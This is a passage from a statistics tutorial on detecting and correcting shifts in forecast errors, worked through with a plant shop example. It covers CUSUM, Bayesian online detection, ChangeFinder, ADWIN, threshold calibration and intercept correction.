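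How well forecast errors reveal a change also depends on the model. Cavalcante (2017), in *An Adaptive Learning System for Time Series Forecasting*, warns that an overfitted model can have large errors both before and after a change, which hides it. In practice, errors also tend to be correlated. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the dependence fades geometrically, the true standard error of a long average is about 1.7 times the estimate that assumes independence. A limit set at three estimated standard errors is then only about 1.7 true standard errors, so false alarms become much more common. A forecaster should therefore check the training-period errors for correlation, using forecasts of data that the model hasn't been fitted to.

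### Summary features and FEDD

Cavalcante's answer is to monitor a description of how the series behaves. His method extends Feature Extraction Drift Detection (FEDD), which the Dutch bank ING used to monitor processor and memory use. As *Prepared for the Unknown* describes it, FEDD works as follows:

1. Compute eight features of the series in a reference window. They are its variance, skewness (asymmetry), kurtosis (how prone it is to extreme values), turning-point rate (how often it changes direction), autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation (how closely values follow earlier ones), and two measures of nonlinear dependence.
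2. Slide the window forward by one observation and compute the features again.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the two lists of features, a and b, which is 1 − (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖). It is 0 when the features have kept the same proportions.
4. Average the distances, giving recent ones more weight, and raise an alarm if the average rises significantly.
5. After an alarm, wait until enough new observations have arrived to fill a new reference window.

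None of the eight features is the mean. If the shop starts making exactly 50 more sales every day, its variance, skewness, kurtosis and autocorrelation end up unchanged, because their formulas subtract the mean of the window. The variance rises while the window contains days from both sides of the change, then returns to normal. A forecaster who misses this temporary signal won't get another from these features, although the forecasts are still 50 too low.

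A scale shift changes the features more. Measured in tens of plants, the shop's sales have a variance of 7.7 and a kurtosis of 3. Multiplying all sales by 1.5, noise included, raises the variance to 17.4 and leaves the kurtosis at 3. The cosine distance computed from these two features alone rises from 0 to 0.02. The other features that measure shape or correlation don't change either, so the alarm depends mainly on the variance.

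Cavalcante's extension uses 23 features, adding measures of trend and seasonality, and gives more weight to features that normally vary little. It still omits the mean, though a forecaster could add it. In his experiments on artificial and real series, monitoring features detected changes more accurately than monitoring raw values or errors. The error-based detectors used a simple neural network, so the comparison depends partly on that network's forecasting accuracy. The experiments also covered many kinds of change. Monitoring features is a natural choice for some of them, such as a new pattern of autocorrelation, but seems roundabout for a plain shift in level or scale.

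Another reason ING used features was that its internal policies on extracting model output ruled out detectors that continuously track a model's performance. Such a rule still permits seasonal differencing if the monitoring team can see the target. If the team may receive only summary statistics, features are the only choice.

Gaps in the data also cause problems, because the features require a continuous series. ING's servers had many missing readings, so the researchers dropped the gaps and joined the remaining data. The features can then be calculated, but joining Tuesday's readings to Friday's, for example, can change the autocorrelation even when server use hasn't changed.

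### The wait for long-horizon errors

A forecaster who predicts sales two weeks ahead has to wait two weeks to learn each forecast's error. This doesn't always delay detection by two weeks, because a forecast made two weeks ago can be checked today. If a shop's average sales rise on Monday, the forecast the old model made for that day two weeks earlier will already be visibly too low by Monday evening.

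The delay comes from waiting for complete forecasts. Suppose the shop issues a 14-day forecast every Sunday and scores it once both weeks are over. At the end of the first week after the shift, the latest complete forecast covers one old week and one new week, so its average error is 25 a day. The average reaches 50 only at the end of the second week. If the shop scored each day as soon as its sales were in, it would have seven errors averaging 50 by the end of the first week.

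Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, use a forecast's errors to trigger retraining only after its whole 96-step horizon has passed. This wait is four days for hourly data, but 96 days for the daily exchange rates among their test sets. To get an earlier warning from these late errors, they train a small neural network to predict whether the average squared error is about to rise. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) instead keeps a separate series of losses for each step of the horizon and tests them in batches that each span one horizon. With a 14-day horizon, each series gains only 26 values a year.

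Some outcomes also arrive late or change afterwards, for example when customers return plants a few days after buying them. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) corrects forecasts using only outcomes that have matured, which avoids reacting to provisional figures but makes the wait longer.

One-day-ahead errors are available sooner, but they can be misleading if the model adapts. After the level shift of 50, the autoregression's one-day-ahead error soon falls to 10, while its two-week-ahead forecasts made after the shift still miss by 48. That larger error can't be measured until two weeks after the first of those forecasts. Some models, including ING's, make no one-day-ahead forecasts because they learn to predict directly from inputs two weeks old. It is therefore sensible to score every forecast daily at the horizon that decisions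 depend on, and to monitor the differenced target as well if the model adapts.

The delays below are for the shop's 50% rise with unchanged noise, using the rough rule of three standard errors.

| Signal | Delay | Blind spots | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonally differenced target | About 3 days, and the signal ends after 7 | Small shifts and slow drift; whether the forecasts have suffered | One earlier season of the target, but no model |
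| Forecast errors | About 2 days if scored daily; up to a full horizon longer if scored only when complete | Shifts the model absorbs; changes in variance alone | Saved forecasts or errors, and a baseline from a stable period |
| Squared forecast errors | Similar to forecast errors | Direction of the change | The same, plus a reliable estimate of normal variance |
| FEDD features | Depends on the window length, with a further wait after each alarm | Level shifts once the window has passed them; whether the forecasts have suffered | A continuous series, or its summary statistics |

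## Running and tuning an online change-point detector

A change-point detector updates a score with each new observation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold brings earlier alarms but more false ones. CUSUM, Bayesian online detection, ChangeFinder and ADWIN are common ways to compute the score. The examples use the shop's forecast errors in the week when average sales rose by half. The average errors from Monday to Thursday, divided by their normal standard deviation of 20, are 2, 2.25, 2.5 and 2.5.

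### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, subtracts an allowance k from each standardised error zₜ and adds up the results:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm comes when it reaches a threshold h. A second sum, with the signs of the errors reversed, detects falls. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the shop gets its alarm on Wednesday:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
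|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in standard deviations | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| After subtracting the allowance | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5.25 |

The sample week's noisy errors (22, 67 and 55 units) give sums of 0.6, 3.45 and 5.7, so the alarm comes on the same day.

The floor at zero limits how much old errors can obscure a recent change. Some econometric versions of CUSUM have no floor and add up every error since monitoring began. Otto and Breitung (2021), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that errors from before a change only add noise to this total. Suppose the shop has 100 ordinary days and then a week of errors averaging 2.5 standard deviations. The expected total is 17.5, but the noise in 107 errors has a standard deviation of 10.3, so the total is only 1.7 standard deviations above zero. The sum of the last seven errors alone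 is 6.6 of its own standard deviations above zero. Otto and Breitung therefore sum backwards from the latest error and try every starting point. The floor achieves much the same with a single stored number, because the sum restarts whenever it hits zero.

The best allowance depends on the size of the shift the forecaster wants to detect. The ideal score for an observation is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable it is after the shift than before. For normal errors and a shift of δ standard deviations, this ratio is δ(z − δ/2), which is proportional to the CUSUM score with an allowance of δ/2. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting a shift of one standard deviation, or 20 plants a day.

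The size of the shift is usually unknown in advance. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a generalised CUSUM that picks the best-fitting shift size at every step. It generally has to revisit past data each time, so practical versions limit how far back they look. Running two or three ordinary CUSUMs with different allowances is a substitute that takes little computation.

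CUSUM can also miss changes whose errors cancel. If 40 sales a week move from Saturday to Sunday, the errors average −2 standard deviations on Saturday and +2 on Sunday. The upward sum reaches about 1.5 on Sunday and returns to zero by Wednesday. Otto and Breitung multiply each error by the model's covariates and monitor a separate sum for each covariate, which would reveal a change confined to Sundays.

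### Bayesian online change-point detection

The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) keeps a probability for every possible run length r, the number of observations since the last change. Each new observation either extends the current run by one or ends it. The prior probability that the run ends is called the hazard. If changes are equally likely at any time and occur every λ observations on average, the hazard is 1/λ.

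For each new observation xₜ, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every run length r, compute π(r), the probability density of xₜ given only the data in that run.
2. Extend each run: P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁…xₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π(r) · (1 − 1/λ).
3. Collect the probability of a new change: P(rₜ = 0, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π(r) · 1/λ, summed over all r.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.
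5. Update the running mean, or whatever other summary the model needs, for each run.

In the shop's case, suppose changes come once a year (λ = 365), and the average error after a change is equally likely to be up or down, with a standard deviation of 40 units. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only two possibilities: a new run began on Monday, or nothing changed. The probability of a new run is 0.6% after Monday's average error, 5% after Tuesday's, 46% after Wednesday's and 94% after Thursday's. A forecaster who acts at 50% gets the alarm on Thursday, a day later than with CUSUM.

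The settings don't matter very much for a shift this large. Thursday's probability would still be 61% if changes came only once in ten years, and 75% if the prior were ten times as wide.

With a constant hazard, the alarm can use the total probability of all short runs or a sudden drop in the most probable run length. It can't use the probability of a run length of zero, because steps 3 and 4 count the newest observation as part of the old run, which makes that probability exactly 1/λ whatever the data. *Detecting Change Signs with Differential MDL Change Statistics for COVID-19 Pandemic Analysis* (2020) uses the expected value of one divided by the run length, which jumps when short runs become probable.

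The basic method assumes that observations within a run are independent and share one distribution, and that the parameters of a new run are independent of the old ones. Any seasonal pattern therefore needs to be removed first. The computation per observation grows with the number of possible run lengths, which can reach the length of the series. Adams and MacKay reduce it by dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability falls below a limit such as 0.0001. The average computation per observation then stays roughly proportional to the expected run length. Both versions are fast enough for daily sales, but the difference is large for readings taken every second.

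### ChangeFinder

ChangeFinder, which Yamanishi and Takeuchi presented at a conference in 2002 and again in the journal article *A Unifying Framework for Detecting Outliers and Change Points from Time Series* (2006), measures how surprising each observation is, then how surprising the recent level of surprise is. It does so with an autoregression that gradually forgets old data. Zhang, Ding and Gao (2024), in *Long Range Switching Time Series Prediction via State Space Model*, write out the fit, which chooses the parameters θ that maximise

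Σ (1 − r)ᵗ⁻ⁱ · log p(xᵢ | earlier values, θ)

Here r is the discount. At r = 0.05, an observation from 20 days ago has about a third of the weight of today's. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Score the new observation as −log p(xₜ), using the model fitted up to the previous day. The less probable the observation, the higher the score.
2. Update the model.
3. Average the scores over the last T observations.
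4. Fit another discounted autoregression to these averages, and score each new average in the same way.
5. Average again, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

For normal errors, the score in step 1 is a constant plus z²/2, where z is the error in standard deviations. A single error of 4.5 standard deviations raises a seven-day average by about 1.4 until that day leaves the window. A whole week of errors averaging 2.5 standard deviations raises it by about 3.1 if the model hasn't yet adapted. The smoothed score therefore responds more to lasting changes than to isolated spikes, though not by a wide margin.

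The score rises after a shift and then returns to normal as the model adapts, so no one has to estimate a new baseline. The computation per observation is constant, and small for a low-order autoregression. The drawback is the number of settings: the order of the model, the discount, the averaging windows and the threshold. The final score also has no natural unit. Haselbeck and Grimm tried ChangeFinder and Bayesian detection on simulated shifts and chose ChangeFinder, but they found their whole procedure sensitive to its settings.

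### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and shortens it when the older and newer parts disagree. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user doesn't have to guess how fast the data change. After adding each new value, ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. If the two means differ by more than ε, it drops the oldest values and reports a change. For values between 0 and 1,

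ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The setting δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. This guarantee assumes independent values but no particular distribution, which makes the limit very cautious for a short series. Suppose the shop has a year of ordinary errors and rescales values between −100 and +100 units to values between 0 and 1, so the shift of 50 units becomes 0.25. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN would need about 110 days to detect the shift. A less cautious formula, which uses the variance in the window, would need about six weeks. With unscaled errors, the alarm would come sooner, but the guarantee would not hold.

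Six weeks is far too long for a shop, but a website with thousands of requests a second may collect the same number of observations in less than a second. This helps to explain why ADWIN is popular as a retraining trigger for data streams. ADWIN compares only means, so it must be run on squared errors to detect a change in variance. An efficient version groups old values into blocks, so memory and computation per observation grow only with the logarithm of the window length.

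| Detector | Assumptions | Work per observation | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Independent errors with a known mean and standard deviation | A few operations | Allowance and threshold |
| Bayesian online detection | Independent data within a run, with a stated distribution and prior | Proportional to the number of run lengths kept | λ, the prior, the alarm rule |
| ChangeFinder | An autoregression describes ordinary behaviour | Constant | Order, discount, windows, threshold |
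| ADWIN | Independent values within a known range | Logarithmic in the window length | δ |

*TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 26 algorithms on 592 series and found that none dominated and that tuning for each dataset was decisive. ChangeFinder ranked behind five methods, including a simple comparison of adjacent windows. The study left Bayesian detection out of the main ranking because the method's total computation grows at least with the square of the series' length. However, most of the algorithms search a complete series, and the scores measure boundary accuracy, not detection delay. For daily forecast errors with a stable baseline, CUSUM is the sensible default, mainly because its false-alarm rate is easy to calculate.

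### False alarms against delay

The average run length to a false alarm is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing changes. The expected detection delay is the average delay when a change does occur. For CUSUM, a standard approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund gives both:

average time to alarm ≈ (e^(−2ab) + 2ab − 1) / (2a²), where b = h + 1.166

In this formula, a is the average standardised error minus the allowance. When a is zero, the time is b². If the shop monitors only for rises, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, then a is −0.5 before any shift and the average run length is 938 days. Monitoring for falls as well halves the average run length to 469 days. The formula assumes independent normal errors and counts the first day after the shift as day one.

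How short could the delay be with a better detector? The answer depends on how different the data are after the change, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures. If f₀ is the probability density before the change and f₁ the density after it, then

D = ∫ f₁(x) · log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

This is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change. For a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2. As the required run length γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

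ln(γ) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the detection delay in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and limiting false alarms to one in γ observations requires ln(γ) units, so detection takes about ln(γ)/D observations. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. In 1971 he showed that CUSUM achieves this delay when the average run length between false alarms is long, even if the average delay is measured for the worst possible change time and earlier data. His result assumes that the detector uses the correct distributions before and after the change.

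The table shows the formula's results for a run length of 938 days. The last column is for a CUSUM whose allowance is half the actual shift and whose threshold is adjusted to keep the same run length.

| Shift in standard deviations | Extra sales a day | D | ln(938)/D | CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 5 | CUSUM tuned to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 55 days | 38 days | 31 days |
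| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 13.7 days | 10.3 days | 10.3 days |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 3.4 days | 3.9 days | 3.3 days |

CUSUM's delay is shorter than the formula gives in several cells because ln(γ)/D describes the limit for very long run lengths. At a run length of 938 days, the formula still overstates the shortest possible delay, especially for small shifts. But it correctly shows that halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. No detector avoids this, so a shop that wants to notice a 10% rise within a week needs less noisy forecasts or more frequent data.

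The same formula works for changes in variance. If the shop's noise rises from 20 to 30 while the mean stays the same, D is 0.22, and the delay is about a month.

The logarithm is good news for anyone choosing a threshold. In *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), CUSUM's run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For the shop, with an allowance of 0.5 and sums for both rises and falls, this gives:

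| Threshold | Average run length | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Delay, 20% rise | Delay, 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 169 days | 88% | 8.3 days | 2.5 days |
| 5 | 469 days | 54% | 10.3 days | 3.0 days |
| 6 | 1,286 days | 25% | 12.3 days | 3.5 days |
| 8 | 26 years | 4% | 16.3 days | 4.5 days |

The yearly chances of a false alarm are based on an exponential distribution for the time to a false alarm, an approximation that Xie and colleagues describe as accurate in practice. In the original example, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays the alarm from Wednesday to Friday and makes false alarms about 20 times rarer.

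A run length of 469 days leaves a better than even chance of a false alarm each year. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process control, which aims for a long average run length, from sequential testing, which fixes the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Haselbeck and Grimm set a threshold on a score, whereas the 5% false-alarm rate in Grundy and colleagues' simulations belongs to the testing approach. A threshold from one approach doesn't carry over to the other.

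The best threshold depends on the costs of false alarms and late detection. Suppose a false alarm takes £300 of staff time, each day of delay loses £200 in sales, and there is one real 50% shift a year. The expected annual costs at thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and 8 are about £1,140, £830, £780 and £900. The differences between 5, 6 and 8 are small, so rough estimates of the two costs are enough.

### What goes wrong and how it looks in the record

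#### Outliers

The coach party that buys 90 extra plants on a Tuesday causes an error of 4.5 standard deviations. CUSUM jumps from 0 to 4, below the alarm threshold of 5. But the sum then takes about eight ordinary days to return to zero, and an error of +32 units on Wednesday would trigger an alarm. In the record, the sum jumps once and then declines slowly, whereas after a real shift it rises in repeated steps.

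Bayesian detection with a normal distribution reacts more strongly. With the settings used above, the probability of a new run jumps to 80% on the day of the coach party and falls to 8% after one day with an error of zero. Waiting one more day before acting would prevent this false alarm.

ChangeFinder can report a change point when its score barely exceeds the threshold. In an example using Twitter data in Hivemall's *Outlier and Change-Point Detection using ChangeFinder*, the outlier score rises from 0.04 to 0.92 at observation 18. The change-point score rises only from 0.00348 to 0.00364, but this crosses the threshold of 0.0035, so the software also reports a change point at observations 18 to 22. A margin this narrow suggests that the threshold needs more testing.

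The simplest remedy is to cap the errors. If the shop caps them at 2.5 standard deviations, no day can add more than 2 to the sum, so an alarm takes at least three days if the sum starts from zero. In the sample week, the cap delays the alarm from Wednesday to Thursday.

*Sequential change point test in the presence of outliers* (2020) uses a smoother method, which weights each observation by its probability density raised to a power α. With α = 0.2 and normal errors, an error of 4.5 standard deviations would count for less than an ordinary error of 1. Unlike a cap, this method also gives little weight to a very large lasting shift, because the shift looks like a series of outliers. If the shop's sales doubled, each day's error of about 5 would count for only 0.4, and the alarm could come later than after a smaller rise.

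#### Correlated errors and a wrong baseline

If errors tend to have the same sign from one day to the next, a few chance errors in the same direction can push the sum over the threshold. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors produces a false alarm from the upward sum every month or two, compared with every 938 days for independent errors. In the record, these alarms follow runs of moderate errors that soon fade without any correction.

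Otto and Breitung mention two corrections. The forecaster can replace the ordinary standard deviation with a long-run one, which accounts for the correlation and is again about 1.7 times as large. Alternatively, the forecaster can first remove the correlation with an autoregressive model, here by subtracting half of yesterday's error from today's. Both corrections are valid, but they slow detection. After the first day, a lasting shift of 50 units counts as 1.4 standard deviations instead of 2.5, and CUSUM's average delay rises from three days to about six. Otto and Breitung also warn that estimating the long-run variance can distort the test in small samples.

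A poor estimate of the standard deviation causes similar problems. If the shop uses 16 instead of 20, the upward sum's run length drops from 938 days to about 180. With only four weeks of baseline errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 13%, so a mistake of this size is not unusual. If alarms come in both directions and no real change explains them, the baseline may be wrong.

#### Slow changes

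Suppose average sales climb from 100 to 150 plants over 200 days, a quarter of a plant a day. ChangeFinder's own model follows the rise and, with a discount of 0.05, lags it by about 5 plants. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, which hardly affects the score. The score may never cross the threshold, although the shop's weekday model ends up 50 plants too low. In the record, the detector score stays flat while the average error grows steadily.

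CUSUM on the errors of a fixed model does better here because its baseline stays fixed. It would normally raise an alarm within about ten weeks, when sales are up by about 17 plants a day. Recalculating the baseline every month would hide much of the rise again. A plot of the 28-day average forecast error, with a fixed limit, is a useful backup check.

#### The wait after an alarm

After an alarm, CUSUM needs a new baseline unless the forecaster corrects the model at once. Suppose the shop spends 28 days collecting one, but sales return to normal after the first 14. The average error in the baseline is then +25, halfway between the two levels. Once monitoring restarts, every ordinary day looks 25 plants too low, and CUSUM raises an alarm for a fall that happened two weeks earlier. This problem usually shows up as two alarms in opposite directions, separated by little more than the waiting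 period.

Keeping the old baseline running alongside the new one avoids this, because errors against the old baseline return to zero as soon as sales return to their old level. Bayesian detection needs no fixed wait, since it starts estimating the new level from the first observation after a change. Its early estimates are rough, however, and in Adams and MacKay's well-drilling data the predicted variance increased immediately after each change.

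### Ignoring small changes and short ones

Many correct alarms are useless because the change they detect is too small to act on. CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would detect a lasting rise of 8 plants a day after about 60 days on average, but that rise may not justify any action. Bastian and colleagues therefore test whether the mean has moved more than a chosen distance Δ from its value in the training period. Their procedure first finds change points by comparing adjacent stretches of data, then checks whether the mean of any stretch lies outside the allowed range. It permits any number of smaller changes.

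One test of the new method used 50 hours of blood-glucose readings from a volunteer with type 1 diabetes and an automatic insulin pump. Four standard monitoring methods raised an alarm before any reading had left the normal range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre. With Δ set at 4, the new method raised none. The baseline came from a night without meals, and glucose rises after breakfast, so the standard methods weren't exactly wrong, but their alarms were of no use to the patient. These data come from one person, but a forecaster whose baseline comes from a quiet season would have the same problem.

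A forecaster can approximate the idea with CUSUM by adding Δ to the allowance. If the shop can absorb 15 extra sales a day, Δ is 0.75 standard deviations and the allowance becomes 1.25. A rise of exactly 15 then causes an alarm once in 938 days on average, while a rise of 50 takes 4.6 days to detect instead of 3. This seems a good trade for most shops.

*Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (Chen and Wu, 2025) extends Bayesian detection to separate lasting changes from collective anomalies, which are short abnormal stretches after which the data return to normal. A three-day flower festival near the shop could cause such an anomaly, and ordinary Bayesian detection would treat its start and end as unrelated changes.

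Chen and Wu's model uses a maximum length for an anomaly, the probability that a change begins, and the probability that a recent change was an anomaly that is now ending. At each step, the algorithm estimates both the latest anomaly and the latest lasting change. The basic version's running time grows with the square of the length of the period it searches. A faster version removes each anomaly once found, which makes the running time linear. In their simulations, the method produced far fewer false alarms than the alternatives they tested.

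No method can tell on the first day whether a rise will last. If the shop allows for anomalies of up to five days, an alarm on Wednesday about a rise that began on Monday stays ambiguous until the weekend, but the shop has to order stock on Thursday. It therefore makes sense to respond to a new alarm with a change that is easy to undo and to leave permanent changes to the model until later.

Averaging the data to smooth out anomalies is not a good alternative. Chen and Wu show a simulated series with a six-step anomaly and an abrupt, lasting change. Averaging over ten steps flattens the anomaly but also makes the abrupt change gradual.

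### Calibrating on past data

Haselbeck and Grimm tuned their detector on 67 simulated scenarios, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each version of their method. They acknowledge that simulated data may not give the best settings for every real series, and suggest altering real past data instead, as the following procedure does.

1. Collect at least a year of forecast errors from a stable period that the model wasn't fitted to, at the horizon that matters for decisions. Note known promotions, closures and data faults. Standardise the errors and check them for correlation and for weekdays with unusually large noise.

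2. Write down the smallest shift worth acting on, how long it has to last, and how many false alarms a year are tolerable. For CUSUM, start with an allowance of half that shift in standard deviations.

3. Build 1,000 artificial years without a shift by joining randomly chosen blocks of two or three whole weeks of errors. Blocks preserve most of the correlation, and whole weeks keep the weekdays in order. Run the detector on each year and raise the threshold until the number of false alarms is acceptable. Don't rely on the normal-distribution tables for this step, since real errors usually have more extreme values.

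4. Return to the original target and repeat the rescaling test from the checklist for deployed models, with factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.7 and many different starting dates. Run the detector on the resulting forecast errors. Simply adding a constant to the old errors would be wrong for a model that adapts, and it would leave out the larger noise that comes with larger sales.

5. Vary the shape of the change as well. Haselbeck and Grimm's simulations set the start, the end, the largest multiplier and the speed at which the multiplier rises and falls. Include slow rises and shifts that last only two weeks.

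6. Insert single-day outliers and three-day anomalies of realistic size, and count how often they cause an alarm.

7. For each setting, record the false alarms a year, the share of shifts missed, and the median and 90th-percentile delay. The average delay alone can hide a few shifts that took months to detect. Choose the setting with the lowest expected cost.

8. Test that setting once on a later period that played no part in steps 3 to 7. Chavelli and colleagues warn that their own tuned scores are optimistic because they chose the settings on the data used for scoring, and the same would happen here.

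9. Repeat steps 1 to 3 whenever someone retrains the model. A better model has smaller errors, so the old standard deviation would make the detector too slow, while a worse model would set off false alarms.

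## Correcting forecasts without retraining

After an alarm, the quickest repair is to keep the model and correct its forecasts. Some corrections multiply the forecast or add to it, and others are built into the model from the start. All of them estimate the target's new size from recent data, which is scarce in the first days after a shift.

### Estimating the scaling factor

The usual estimate divides recent values by values at the same point of earlier seasons:

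ĉ = (sum of the last n values) / (sum of the values for the same n days in earlier seasons, averaged)

The shop's alarm came on Wednesday, the third day of the rise. Sales averaged 120, 135 and 150 on those three days, compared with 80, 90 and 100 before, so a three-day window gives a correction factor of 405/270 = 1.5. A seven-day window that evening still includes four days from before the rise, Thursday to Sunday, so it gives 835/700 = 1.19. Forecasts multiplied by 1.19 would still be a fifth too low.

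A short window avoids the old days but gives a noisier estimate. The last column below shows the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

| Window on Wednesday evening | Old days in it | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 days | 0 | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 days | 1 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
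| 7 days | 4 | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

These figures assume the denominator comes from long-run weekday averages. If the shop divides by last week's sales alone, the standard deviation of the three-day estimate rises from 0.13 to 0.23. Averaging the last four weeks before the change lowers it to 0.16.

For a small shift, the contaminated seven-day window can give a better estimate than the three-day window. If sales rise by 10%, the typical error is 0.10 for the seven-day window and 0.13 for the three-day window. But leaving the forecasts unchanged is equivalent to using a factor of 1, which is also off by 0.10, so neither estimate is worth using at this stage.

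Ideally, the window starts at the change point, which the detector can help to find. The natural choice is the day after the sum was last zero with CUSUM, or the start of the most probable run with Bayesian detection. The forecaster can then keep the start fixed and let the window grow. In the sample week, the estimate is 1.53 on Wednesday and 1.54 on Sunday, when its standard deviation is down to 0.08.

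The first estimate after an alarm for a rise tends to be too high, because the alarm comes when recent errors are unusually large. For CUSUM to climb from 0 to 5 in three days, the errors must add up to at least 6.5 standard deviations, or 130 plants. If chance alone caused this climb between Monday and Wednesday, the estimated factor would be at least 400/270 = 1.48, even though the scale had not changed. Data from days after the alarm don't have this bias, so it is worth checking the factor against them before relying on it.

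Ratios are also unreliable for products that sell only one or two units at a time. If a product sells one unit one week and four the next, the ratio is 4, but that is weak evidence of a real change in scale. Pooling the sales of similar products before computing the ratio gives a steadier estimate.

### Multiplying or adding

Multiplying the shop's forecasts by 1.5 corrects the average for every day of the week. Adding 50 to each forecast instead gives 130 on Monday and 190 on Saturday, when the true averages are 120 and 210. Over the week, the RMSE is 20 after multiplying and 22.2 after adding, compared with 54.7 for the uncorrected forecasts. With the three-day estimates available on Wednesday evening, the RMSE would be 23.9 after multiplying and 25.5 after adding.

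The opposite mistake also adds little error. If the shop loses the customer who bought 30 plants a day, and the forecaster multiplies by 0.7 instead of subtracting 30, the RMSE rises from 20 to 20.8. Choosing the wrong kind of correction therefore does much less harm than making none, although the shop would still run short on Saturdays.

Multiplying can overshoot when the model has already adapted. After a level shift from 100 to 150, the autoregression with φ = 0.8 forecasts 140 by itself, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 210. The remedy is to divide any past values of the target by the factor before they enter the model, and multiply afterwards:

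ŷ = ĉ · f(x/ĉ)

The autoregression then receives 150/1.5 = 100 and forecasts 100, and multiplying by 1.5 gives the corrected forecast of 150. Other covariates, such as temperature, stay unchanged. The same formula helps a regression tree, since its inputs return to their training range and the multiplication raises the highest value it can forecast. Haselbeck and Grimm also refit their model on rescaled history.

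### Intercept correction and its price

Econometricians more often add a recent forecast error to the forecast, a method called intercept correction. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) describes the most common form as adding the last available error to every forecast over the coming period.

The cost is easy to derive. Suppose the target has shifted by d, so the model's errors are d + εₜ, where the noise εₜ is independent from day to day with variance σ². After the correction, tomorrow's error is

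(d + εₜ₊₁) − (d + εₜ) = εₜ₊₁ − εₜ

The correction removes the bias, but the error now contains two days' noise, with variance 2σ². Without the correction, the mean squared error would have been d² + σ². The correction therefore reduces the mean squared error only if d² is larger than σ², that is, if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the noise.

Averaging the last m errors reduces the variance to σ²(1 + 1/m), and the correction lowers the RMSE if the shift exceeds σ/√m. The table gives the RMSE with the shop's noise of 20 and the same shift every day, assuming that all the averaged errors come from after the change.

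| | No correction | Last error | Average of 7 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 50 a day | 53.9 | 28.3 | 21.4 |
| Rise of 10 a day | 22.4 | 28.3 | 21.4 |
| No change | 20.0 | 28.3 | 21.4 |

The shop can instead add only part of the last error to its next forecast. The best fraction to add is d²/(d² + σ²), where d is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation. This is 0.86 for a shift of 50 and 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

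Adding half of the previous error to the next forecast is a useful default correction. Liu and Vasnev start with an old example that averages two forecasts of the passenger miles airlines flew in each month of 1953. The errors of this average had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, and adding half of the previous month's error cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103. The correction reduced April's error from 20 to 9.5, but it changed May's from −3 to −13 because it added half of April's original error to a forecast that was already too high.

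They also simulated 120 months of errors whose persistence changed halfway. When the errors became much less persistent, adding half the last error raised the mean squared error after the break by 11%. Estimating the share from all past errors raised it by 21%, because the estimate still relied on the old, persistent errors. When persistence increased instead, the two corrections reduced the mean squared error by 45% and 38%. The simulations show that a correction that once helped can later make forecasts worse, but they don't show how the methods cope with a level shift, because the errors' long-run mean stayed at zero.

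In quarterly forecasts of the US economy, Liu and Vasnev found that the benefit of correction had largely disappeared four quarters ahead. A lasting level shift wouldn't fade this way. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether the errors come from a lasting shift or a temporary disturbance before correcting forecasts for distant dates.

Two mistakes are common. The first is to add Saturday's error to Sunday's forecast, which makes the shop's forecast 30 too high on average. Using the error as a percentage of the forecast, or taking it from the same weekday, avoids this. The second is to compute the next correction from the corrected forecast's error. After a perfect correction that error is zero, so the next day's forecast gets no correction and the original error of 50 returns. Continuing to run the uncorrected model and taking the errors from it avoids this. Those errors also show when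 sales have returned to normal and the correction should end.

#### Corrections from earlier shocks

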